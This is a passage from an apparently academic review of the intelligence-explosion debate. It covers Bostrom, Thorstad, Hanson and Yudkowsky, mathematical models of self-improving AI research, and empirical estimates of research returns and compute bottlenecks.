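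The eighteenfold increase in effort weakens Bostrom's argument less than Thorstad suggests. If transistor counts doubled every two years over that period, both the counts and the number of transistors added each year grew about three-millionfold. Each additional transistor therefore took far less effort, even though each doubling took more, and Bostrom defines recalcitrance per unit rather than per doubling. If intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors, recalcitrance would have fallen nearly as fast as he assumed, and the formula would still give hyperbolic growth.

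Thorstad's reply succeeds only if intelligence rose much more slowly than hardware. If intelligence rose by equal steps while the effort increased eighteenfold, each step took eighteen times as much effort at the end as at the beginning. His objection to Bostrom therefore depends on his claim about computing power and intelligence, which depends on the scale chosen to measure intelligence.

Bostrom has other reasons to expect low recalcitrance. The first working emulation of a human brain might be easy to simplify and speed up. An AI might gain a lot by absorbing a huge body of text, such as the Library of Congress, or by running on better hardware. Thorstad finds these developments plausible but sees no reason to think that they would make a system superintelligent. He points out that humanity already has the Library of Congress and has made only limited gains from it.

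Bostrom also suggests that one clever software insight might be enough, or that an AI might pass a threshold beyond which its general reasoning drives its own improvement. Thorstad says these suggestions restate the hope of an intelligence explosion without giving evidence for it.

### Many small insights or a few deep ones

Before Bostrom's book appeared, Hanson had already disputed the idea that one insight might be enough. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts from late 2008 in which the two argued about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly ("foom" is slang for such a takeoff). Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which makes tools that improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most of the world's industries. He asked what it would take to convince an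 investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. Groups of tools do sometimes improve one another rapidly, he wrote, but these bursts usually end soon, and no more than three in history have substantially changed the growth of the world economy.

His real-world example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. The team developed the mouse and a working hypertext system, and its famous 1968 demonstration also included video conferencing and email. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up.

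Hanson thought that most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as key ideas, and that these insights usually build up across a large community of people who make and use the tools. He did not think the team had merely missed a few key ideas, and he doubted that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. If AI develops in the same way, no single discovery will set off an explosion, and a small project working in secret will fall behind the rest of the world.

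Yudkowsky replied in comments on these posts that Engelbart's project had too little of what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work or changes its own structure. He thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Engelbart's tools helped people who still thought at the same speed as before, so the people were a bottleneck. An AI that does the research itself might remove that bottleneck.

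One failed project is weak evidence, especially when it lost its funding. Hanson's claim about small insights matters more for who would benefit from an intelligence explosion than for whether one would happen. Thousands of AI systems could find thousands of small improvements, and progress might then be very fast without any one project taking over the world. Hanson himself listed "lumpy design", where quality depends on a few crucial choices, as one factor that lets a competitor pull far ahead, and information leaks as one that keeps competitors close together. His argument is strongest where the small insights have to come from users, because an AI cannot get those just by thinking faster.

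### A more modest claim

In *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson reply to recent philosophical critics by separating a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, and that the arguments for it are considerably more forceful and the objections less compelling. They also defend strong growth directly, with evidence from machine learning and a mathematical model of when it would occur.

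*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of a talk, rejects the most extreme takeoffs as highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could, in a short time, change AI capabilities in ways that matter for safety. Such a change would be much smaller than the growth over several orders of magnitude that Thorstad argues against.

Thorstad's reasons are not equally strong against a claim like this. The claim is less extraordinary, so the burden of proof is lighter. The supply of ideas is also less of a problem, and Thorstad says that falling research productivity may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what people already know. Physical limits on transistor size matter little if software can improve enough before anyone reaches them.

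Bottlenecks still count against the modest claim. If AI can speed up nine-tenths of the work, progress could become up to ten times faster, which could be enough to matter for safety. If it can speed up only half, progress can at most double. The disagreement then becomes a practical one about how much of AI research AI can speed up, and how much is waiting for experiments to finish or factories to open.

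The relation between computing power and intelligence also affects how much research a laboratory gets from more chips. When Kirk-Giannini shared the paper online, a commenter objected to its assumption that doubling the computing power doubles the number of AI researchers. The commenter wrote that ChatGPT needs exponentially more computing power for linear gains in accuracy, and that identical copies of one system lack the different ideas and training that new hires bring.

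Kirk-Giannini answered that accuracy on one task is the wrong comparison, since the copies would work on many tasks at once. He imagined making copies of Ava, a talented researcher at a leading laboratory. The copies would start with the same ideas but could retrain and develop new ones, whereas a laboratory that keeps hiring has to accept less and less talented people. The commenter agreed that a few copies might increase output in proportion, but expected a large company made up entirely of Avas to share all her blind spots. Neither had measurements of how much research many copies of one system can do together.

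## What mathematical models of self-improvement show

Bostrom's three kinds of growth are cases of a more general equation. Let A be some measure of an AI system's ability, and suppose that the speed at which A grows depends on A itself:

rate of change of A = k × A^r

The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r sets how much a better system speeds up its own improvement. In Bostrom's hyperbolic case, r is 2, so doubling A quadruples the amount added each year. In his exponential case, r is 1, and doubling A doubles that amount. In his linear case, r is 0, and doubling A makes no difference to it.

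The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that when r is between 0 and 1, A grows faster than a straight line, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. When r is above 1, the percentage rate keeps rising and the growth is hyperbolic, so if A starts at 1, it becomes infinite after 1 ÷ (k × (r − 1)) years.

Suppose that k is 1.1 a year and A starts at 1. At r = 1, A then triples every year. Moving r slightly to either side gives these times:

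| Rise in A | r = 0.9 | r = 1 | r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousandfold | 9.0 years | 6.3 years | 4.5 years |
| Millionfold | 27.1 years | 12.6 years | 6.8 years |
| Billionfold | 63.1 years | 18.8 years | 7.9 years |
| Infinite | never | never | 9.1 years |

All three systems start at the same growth rate. After a thousandfold rise, the percentage rate has halved at r = 0.9 and doubled at r = 1.1. The first thousandfold rise takes only twice as long at r = 0.9 as at r = 1.1, but a billionfold rise takes eight times as long. Crossing the threshold at r = 1 therefore affects later growth much more than it affects the first thousandfold rise.

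Showing that r is slightly below 1 therefore rules out infinite growth, but not a thousandfold rise within a decade. The pace k matters just as much in the early years. If k were 0.11 instead of 1.1, every time in the table would be ten times longer, and even the system with r = 1.1 would need 45 years for its first thousandfold rise.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Exponential growth often describes the start of a process well and then fails as the process runs into a limit, and he thinks hyperbolic growth could be useful in the same way. Something the model leaves out must then have slowed the growth by the date at which the curve becomes infinite.

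### Where the exponent comes from

Several recent models of self-improving AI derive r from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

rate of change of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The other two parameters describe two ways research yields less than expected.

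The duplication parameter λ is at most 1, and it is lower when people working at the same time repeat or hinder one another's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by about 52 percent. Kirk-Giannini and his commenter were in effect arguing about λ when they disagreed over how much a company staffed by copies of one researcher could achieve.

The harder-ideas parameter β is above 0, as in Thorstad's pond, where each fish takes longer to catch than the last. If β is 0.5, doubling A raises the amount added to A each year by 41 percent, but because A has doubled, its percentage growth rate falls by 29 percent.

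With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so percentage growth keeps slowing, as Thorstad expects. Human technology has avoided this slowdown because the number of researchers has grown. If research labour grows at a steady percentage rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. The ratio λ/β is the return to research, or the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Economists can estimate it from past data.

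AI changes the equation by making research labour depend on A. Suppose that AI does all the research. Let C be the computing power available to run it, and let A now be its efficiency, the amount of research labour that each unit of computing power supplies. AI labour is then C × A. Putting this in place of L gives:

rate of change of A = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1 − β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If C stays fixed, this reduces to the first equation, with r equal to 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which speeds up progress by a factor of 2^λ, but new ideas also become harder to find, which cuts the percentage growth rate by a factor of 2^β. Growth therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β. With λ at 0.6, a β of 0.5 gives r = 1.1 and a β of 0.7 gives r = 0.9.

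In this model, then, Thorstad's objection from the supply of ideas succeeds only if β is at least as large as λ.

The derivation assumes that AI can do every part of the research and that a fixed stock of computing power does not otherwise hold it back. Ord also points out that it describes an explosion in efficiency, or in labour, rather than in intelligence, because computers run more and more AI researchers of unchanged ability. He regards this as something like a lower bound, since the AI could also work on making itself more intelligent, but nobody has yet modelled this properly.

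### Rounds of improvement take time

If A grows at a rate of k × A^r, any growth faster than exponential has a vertical asymptote, meaning that A goes to infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that not all faster-than-exponential growth does this. If the yearly growth rate is instead A multiplied by its natural logarithm, and A starts at 2, it reaches about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 million billion after four. A eventually overtakes every exponential but remains finite at every date.

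Growth like this could occur if each AI researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the total number of researchers, because they learn a little from one another. Ord concedes that few equations behave this way, and that duplicated work or harder ideas could easily push growth outside this narrow range.

Ord's other argument makes such growth much more likely. The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, but people or machines have to design, train and test an AI system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of each cycle the generation time, a term from the study of epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

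With r = 2 and k = 1, continuous improvement takes A from 1 to infinity in a year. If each year's improvement arrives only at the end of the year, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. A finite number of finite jumps cannot add up to infinity. An asymptote requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the generation time has to approach zero quickly enough for the total time to stay finite.

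In Yudkowsky's example, successive doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, so the generation time falls fast enough for infinitely many doublings to fit into a finite period. Ray Solomonoff had published similar arithmetic in 1985. But if the first round takes a year, the second takes half a year, the third takes a third of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit, so capability does not become infinite by any finite date, however much each round achieves.

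A lower limit on the generation time can turn unbounded growth within a finite time into exponential growth. If each round multiplies A by 1.2, the first round takes 12 months, and every later round takes three-quarters as long as the one before, then infinitely many rounds fit into 48 months and A grows without limit. If no round can take less than one month, A rises only about ninefold by month 48 and then grows exponentially, by a factor of about nine each year.

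Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. Developing better ways to train a model takes months, while changing the software around a finished model can take seconds. The fastest kinds of improvement cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so he expects them to run out unless the slower ones also advance. This is a judgement about engineering that the mathematics doesn't prove, but it is consistent with Chalmers's induction, which counts generations without specifying how long each takes.

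Ord suggests that an intelligence explosion might go through several phases. Growth would be exponential while people do the research, then accelerate as AI shortens each round of research. Once the rounds could not get any shorter, growth would become exponential again at a much faster rate, until ability approached some upper limit.

This argument counts against an intelligence explosion in the strict sense, but much less against Good's and Chalmers's looser claim. Ord himself warns that AI research could become dangerously fast even if AI only sped it up by a constant factor.

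### Adding up the feedback loops

A single exponent also doesn't show how AI speeds up its own improvement. Cunningham and colleagues draw the process as a diagram in which arrows connect the inputs and outputs of AI research. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage change in the output when the input rises by 1 percent.

Their baseline model has two loops, both starting from algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability. In the first loop, existing efficiency directly makes further improvements easier or harder to find. In the second, more efficient training produces a more capable model, which then helps to find further improvements. The strength of each loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If everything outside the loops stays constant, growth accelerates when the two strengths add up to more than 1.

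For example, suppose that a 1 percent rise in efficiency directly speeds up further improvements by 0.5 percent. It also raises capability by 0.5 percent, and each 1 percent rise in capability speeds up improvements by 0.8 percent. The second loop has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4, and the total is 0.9, which is below 1, so percentage growth slows. If each 1 percent rise in capability instead sped up improvements by 1.2 percent, the second loop would have a strength of 0.6, the total would be 1.1, and growth would accelerate.

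The exponent 1 + λ − β is a special case of this sum. The direct loop contributes 1 − β, and the loop through AI labour contributes λ because labour rises in proportion to efficiency. But Cunningham and colleagues do not assume that elasticities stay constant, so a total that is above 1 today may not stay above 1.

Bottlenecks lower the total as growth proceeds. If AI can do only some research tasks, human labour becomes scarce. Research may also run short of data, or of computing power for experiments, for running the AI researchers or for training new models. A shortage matters less when other inputs can easily replace the scarce one.

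A bottleneck inside the algorithms can limit self-improvement to a temporary growth spurt. Suppose that training consists of two processes with equal costs, and AI can improve only the second. At first, a 1 percent saving on the second process reduces the total cost by 0.5 percent. Once the second process has become ten times cheaper, it accounts for only one-eleventh of the total, so another 1 percent saving reduces the total by about 0.09 percent. Each saving therefore reduces the effect of the next, and the acceleration ends unless AI also learns to improve the first process.

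A low limit on possible improvement has a similar effect. If the code that performs calculations on a chip already runs at 50 percent of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. Some other algorithms have improved by factors of ten or more and may still have much room to improve. Cunningham and colleagues consider growth spurts likely, because AI will probably be better at some parts of the work than at others.

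They also describe a more awkward limit, which arises if better algorithms help only large training runs. A laboratory with fixed computing power would then eventually discover methods it could not use. But researchers may have developed methods suited to large runs because their computing power was growing. If it stopped growing, they or their AI systems might look for methods that make better use of small runs.

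### Other research sectors and the wider economy

Assuming fixed computing power is useful for testing whether software could improve itself unaided, but better software might also help people design and pay for better chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research as a network in which progress and automation in one sector make research in others more productive.

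In a hypothetical economy with two sectors, software and chips, a 1 percent advance in either sector makes further improvements come 0.7 percent faster in that sector and 0.4 percent faster in the other. Progress in either sector alone would slow down. But when both advance by 1 percent, improvements in each come 1.1 percent faster, and growth accelerates. For larger networks with unequal links, economists arrange these effects, called elasticities, in a matrix and calculate its dominant eigenvalue, the overall multiplier of the network, which is 1.1 in this example. Cunningham and colleagues explain that growth accelerates when this number exceeds 1.

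The network can also include an economic loop, in which more capable AI raises a company's revenue or a whole economy's output, and some of that money funds further research. Chips are then no longer an outside input, and investment could accelerate growth even if the software loop alone were too weak to do so. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly than the software loop.

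In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that growth becomes infinite within six years if AI automates all software research and 5 percent of work in other sectors. The full automation of software research is an assumption of the simulation, not a result. Ord's argument about generation times also applies to any prediction of infinite growth, so it is safer to read the six-year figure as a sign of very rapid growth under these assumptions. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks do not change the conclusion if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

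### A reproduction number for AI research

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for AI research:

reproduction number = (share of the gain that survives × possible gain) ÷ increase in difficulty

A small advance in AI could make later research more productive, but only part of this possible gain survives, because some of the AI's contributions fail testing or never get into the next system. The same advance also makes further progress harder. The reproduction number is the surviving gain divided by the added difficulty. If an advance could make later research 3 percent more productive, half of that gain survives, and further progress becomes 1 percent harder, the reproduction number is 1.5. A small extra gain leads to larger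 gains in later rounds if the number is above 1, and its effect fades if the number is below 1.

Burtsev's threshold closely resembles Cunningham and colleagues', but the form of the equation highlights different consequences. In the simplest version, hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. A laboratory can therefore advance very fast while the number is below 1, or pass 1 so gradually that nobody notices at first. This makes the speed of progress alone poor evidence for or against self-amplification.

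Gains can compound only as fast as each improvement helps produce the next system. With a reproduction number of 1.5, an extra gain can grow by at most half in each development cycle, no matter how much research the laboratory does. Ord reaches a similar conclusion by counting rounds.

Burtsev also shows how an explosion could end. If a given set of methods has an upper limit, progress becomes harder as AI approaches it, and the reproduction number eventually falls below 1. A scientific breakthrough could raise the limit and start a new period of amplification. Burtsev illustrates this with two arbitrary milestones on the way to the limit, artificial general intelligence (AGI) at half the distance and artificial superintelligence (ASI) at four-fifths:

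| Feedback from AI to AI research | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Weak, reproduction number always below 1 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Moderate, slightly above 1 for a time | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Strong | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Very strong | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

In Burtsev's model, feedback that never reaches the threshold still brings ASI forward by about 22 years, so a reproduction number below 1 does not make self-improvement unimportant. The dates themselves are weak evidence. Burtsev chose the 24 years to fit expert surveys and had no direct estimates for the strength of the feedback. The wait for ASI without feedback is long because progress is assumed to slow with the square of the remaining distance, and this long wait is why feedback can save so many years.

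The same mathematics applies to laboratories that learn from one another. Suppose each of three laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.6 from its own work and gains 0.25 from each of the other two. The total for each is 1.1, so the group amplifies improvements even though no laboratory could alone. Hanson's many small insights could add up to an explosion in this way, without any one project getting far ahead.

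### Why cheaper AI and more capable AI are both needed

Most of these models treat AI labour as a single quantity, so that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that, on this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

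Tadepalli's model divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of them that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of work that each unit of computing power does on those tasks. The number of human researchers and the stock of computing power are both fixed. As the general level of AI technology rises by 1 percent, efficiency rises by η percent and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ percent. Growth accelerates indefinitely only if two conditions hold:

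λ × η > β

λ × μ > (1 − σ) × β

The parameters λ and β have the same roles as in Jones's equation. The new parameter σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less work on another. If efficiency rises in step with technology, so that η is 1, the first condition is that λ exceeds β. The second condition is an additional requirement that the simpler model does not include.

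Efficiency alone cannot sustain the acceleration, because the tasks left to people become a bottleneck. If AI does 90 percent of the tasks instantly and all the people move to the rest, research runs at most 10 times faster when the tasks must be done in fixed proportions (σ = 0), as in the 100-hour project. When σ is 0.5, the limit is 100 times, because extra work on the automated tasks partly makes up for the shortage of human work. How strong the bottleneck objection is therefore depends heavily on how far one kind of research work can replace another.

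Greater capability alone does not produce an intelligence explosion either, because the same computing power has to cover more tasks. The AI workforce grows only if AI becomes more efficient. Without that, a laboratory with 1,000 people and enough computing power for the equivalent of 1,000 AI researchers can never do more research than 2,000 people could, however many tasks it automates.

In this model, growth can accelerate without end even if some tasks always remain for people, provided that the share of tasks people do shrinks fast enough. This answers the strongest version of the bottleneck objection, that any task left to people must eventually stop the acceleration. The objection would succeed if the human share stopped shrinking at, say, 10 percent.

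Tadepalli drew values for the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. The efficiency condition held in 56 percent of the draws, the capability condition in 85 percent, and both in 49 percent. Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

The model leaves out experimental compute, which Tadepalli counts among the biggest potential bottlenecks. It also does not cover full automation of research. If AI became better than any person at choosing research directions, the model would treat that only as higher efficiency at one task, so it may miss one way an explosion could happen.

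### Testing the conditions

All of these results have the form "if the elasticities are this large, growth will accelerate". Algebra can prove that conditional and reveal when an argument relies on a hidden assumption about generation times or bottlenecks. The size of the elasticities can't be derived this way and has to be estimated from measurements of AI research, and the models also show why those measurements will be hard to interpret.

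Small differences near the threshold barely show at first but have large consequences later. In the example with k = 1.1, A after one year is 2.8 at r = 0.9, 3.0 at r = 1 and 3.2 at r = 1.1. Measures of AI ability are too rough to separate such cases reliably. Ord adds that even an exact measurement over a single period could mislead, because an asymptote depends on how the process behaves throughout. Growth that accelerates now may slow later, or the reverse. He treats an elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and would also look at how the elasticity is changing and how far the generation time can fall.

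Whether growth is faster than exponential can depend on whether one measures A or its logarithm, which is the difficulty that Chalmers conceded. That choice does not affect whether the growth has an asymptote, because if A goes to infinity on some date, so does its logarithm. But an asymptote on one measure may be unremarkable on another. For example, if a system stops making mistakes on a set of tasks, its average time between failures becomes infinite, but its success rate only rises to 100 percent, and it might be no better than before at anything else.

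The return to research is easier to measure than most of these quantities, because measuring it requires only the growth rates of efficiency and research effort. But the available figures come mostly from years when people did nearly all of the research.

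## Estimates from historical research data

The best-known measurements of research productivity come from economists who were not writing about AI. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. They estimate that number by dividing research spending by researchers' wages, which gives the number of researchers the money would hire.

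The clearest example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law. The research effort behind it rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, a figure Thorstad cited against Bostrom. Chip density kept growing at the same rate, so research productivity fell to about one-eighteenth of its earlier level, a decline of about 6.5 percent a year. The paper reports that ideas were getting harder to find in every area it examined.

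These findings support Thorstad's claim about the supply of ideas, but they don't show that automated research would slow down. In the simplest model of full automation, it would slow down only if the return to research were below 1. Chip density grew at a continuous rate of about 35 percent a year and research effort at about 7 percent, so the return was about 5. For the whole US economy, *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) derives a return of about 0.32 from Bloom and colleagues' central estimate. Ideas became harder to find in both cases, but only the economy-wide return is below 1.

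### Returns to software research

Erdil and colleagues also question whether such data can show that research effort drives progress at all. They refitted the US figures for 1948 to 2014, in which total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) grew by 1.41 percent a year and research effort by 5.15 percent. Their estimate of the return, about 0.25, is close to the original. But the two series rise so closely together that, for estimating the duplication and harder-ideas parameters separately, the 66 yearly observations are only about as useful as three would be.

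The estimates are consistent with a duplication parameter of zero, which would mean that extra researchers made no difference. Measured research productivity would then fall as firms hired more people, even if ideas had not become harder to find. It is reasonable to believe on other grounds that research drives progress, but the estimated return depends on that belief and on having counted the right researchers.

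The chess program Stockfish provides better data, because its developers frequently publish measurements of its strength and the number of tests they run. Erdil and colleagues convert strength into efficiency by treating a gain of about 99 Elo points as equivalent to doubling the computing power. Between 2013 and 2024, efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests by 23 percent, and dividing the first rate by the second gives a return of 2.4. A statistical model that allows for sudden jumps, such as the one in 2020 when Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a neural network, gives only 0.83. The standard error of that estimate is 0.15, so the true return could be above or below 1.

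For four other kinds of software they had only a single long-run rate of improvement each. They combined it with weak prior assumptions and counted the authors publishing in each field as the research effort:

| Field | Period | Return by simple division | Median estimate | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
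| SAT solvers (programs that test logical formulas) | 1997–2018 | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming (optimisation under linear constraints) | 1998–2018 | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

All four medians are above 1, which favours the intelligence explosion thesis, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes a return below 1. That estimate uses a rate of progress inferred from a remark that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. Each field has only one observation, so nobody can check whether the model fits.

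Counting only authors also leaves out the computers they used. If computing power for experiments grew faster than the number of authors, total research effort did too, and the true return was lower than estimated. This matters especially for AI, where laboratories have bought chips while also hiring people.

### How fast AI algorithms have improved

For language models, even the rate of efficiency growth is uncertain. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of models and estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that efficiency doubled every eight months, or grew 2.8-fold a year. Parker Whitfill later argued that models with better algorithms also tended to use more computing power, and that correcting for this might reduce the estimated total gain about tenfold.

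Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions had produced the gain. They removed improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more computing power it then needed to reach the same error. Most improvements saved less than half of the computing power. Multiplied together, the individual savings came to a factor of 21.7, but all the improvements combined saved only a factor of 7.9 because their effects partly overlapped. The total remained below a factor of 100 even when they added published estimates for inventions they had not tested.

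Most of the missing gain seems to come from inventions that help large models more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues trained a series of transformers, the design behind today's language models, and a series of LSTMs, an older design. The LSTMs needed about 8 times as much computing power as the transformers to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending these trends to the computing power typical of a notable model in 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain comes from the switch to transformers and a later change in how laboratories divided computing power between bigger models and more data.

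The estimate extrapolates far beyond the tests, in which the largest transformer had 29 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A small error in either trend would greatly change the result for a much larger model. Better settings for the LSTMs might also narrow the gap. The analysis stops in 2023, so it excludes later methods such as training models to reason at length before answering.

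Even so, the finding makes any single rate of "algorithmic progress" hard to interpret. Suppose a laboratory trains the same modern design at a larger scale each year. The design's advantage over an LSTM grows with scale, so its measured efficiency rises by about 63 percent a year even though nobody has invented anything. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the same design stays twice as efficient, so measured progress is zero.

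This weakens any forecast that assumes AI researchers could continue the historical growth of efficiency on a fixed stock of chips, because part of that growth may have come from increases in computing power. However, Cunningham and colleagues noted that researchers may have chosen methods suited to large runs because their computing power was growing.

### Whether researchers can replace computing power

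If computing power stopped growing, extra AI researchers would speed up progress only to the extent that their work could substitute for more computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If wages double relative to the price of computing power, a company with an elasticity of 2 will use four times as much computing power per researcher. With an elasticity of 0, it will keep the same ratio.

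Suppose that labour and computing power begin with equal weight, and AI multiplies labour by 100 while computing power stays fixed. Research effort rises about thirtyfold if the elasticity of substitution between them is 2, tenfold if it is 1, and just under twofold if it is 0.5. If the elasticity is below 1 and computing power is fixed, there is a limit to how far adding researchers can raise effort.

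Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that if the elasticity is below 1 and no chips are added, algorithms can improve explosively only if each improvement makes the next proportional gain easier to find. In that case a fixed team of human researchers could also set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible. The experimental-compute bottleneck is therefore close to a decisive objection to a software-only explosion, provided that the elasticity is below 1.

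To estimate it, they collected 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. For each, they estimated the number of employees, the average wage, the rental price of chips and the computing power used for research. They then tested how computing power per employee changed as wages rose relative to the rental price of chips.

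In the first version of the model, the two inputs to research are employees and raw computing power. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58, so the two are strong substitutes in this version, and a shortage of chips would not necessarily stop an intelligence explosion.

The second version replaces computing power with the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of computing power became cheaper. If people could easily replace experiments, this rise in price would have led companies to hire many more employees than they did. The estimated elasticity of substitution is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this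 one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that more researchers achieve nothing without more of these experiments.

Both results are fragile. Whitfill and Wu call the first "qualitatively similar" in all their checks, but calculating the price of computing power differently lowers it to 0.89, which is on the other side of the threshold. If the first version were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, but the result changed completely.

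The second stays close to zero in most checks, but it depends on an assumption about research computing power. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on this, so they always set it at one-third of the computing power used for training. As they acknowledge, this fixes the number of frontier experiments by assumption. It also puts the same training figures on both sides of the regression. The constant ratio is itself doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 percent of its R&D computing power for experiments and only 10 percent for final training runs.

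The choice between the versions depends on how much researchers can learn about large models from small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues give some reason to prefer the second, because an invention that helps mainly at large scale is easy to miss in a small test. But AI systems doing research might become better than people at predicting large results from small ones, which would get them more frontier experiments out of the same chips. Whitfill and Wu do not model this improvement.

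### A rough calibration for 2026

Cunningham and colleagues combine several of these estimates to ask whether AI progress could now accelerate with no growth in outside inputs. Their condition, a rearrangement of the feedback-loop sum, has three factors:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

To calculate the return to research, they use Ho and colleagues' estimate that algorithmic efficiency roughly triples each year. They assume that research effort has also tripled each year, because staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Since the two growth rates are equal, the return is 1.

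Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score. Across past models, scores are about 0.065 points higher for each 1 percent increase in training compute. They assume the same gain for each 1 percent increase in algorithmic efficiency, which makes the third factor 6.5.

The product then exceeds 1 if the middle factor exceeds 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. At that threshold, each full point makes research 15 percent more productive. A 1 percent gain in efficiency raises the score by 0.065 points, which adds about 1 percent to research effort, and with a return of 1 this produces another 1 percent gain in efficiency. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so the company would have reached the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its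 research 15 percent more productive.

They estimate that the actual effect is 9 percent a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold rise spread evenly over 16 points is about 9 percent a point. With this estimate, the product of the three factors is a little under 0.6.

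Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. The figure also covers only human work, which is one part of research. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, as one estimate of its share of model-development costs suggests, a 9 percent gain in staff productivity per point produces only about 3 percent more research. On these assumptions, the feedback loop is much too weak for self-sustaining acceleration.

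However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4, the average gain would still be 9 percent per point, but each of the last 4 points would have added about 19 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

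The threshold itself depends heavily on how fast algorithms have improved. Besides the tripling, Cunningham and colleagues list two estimates that also cover improvements made after a model's initial training, one of 3.5 times a year and a 2026 estimate by Ho of 10 times. If everything else in the calculation stays the same, the requirement changes as follows:

| Yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per point |
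|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times (Gundlach and colleagues) | 0.68 | 23 percent |
| 3 times (used in the calibration) | 1.00 | 15 percent |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13 percent |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7 percent |

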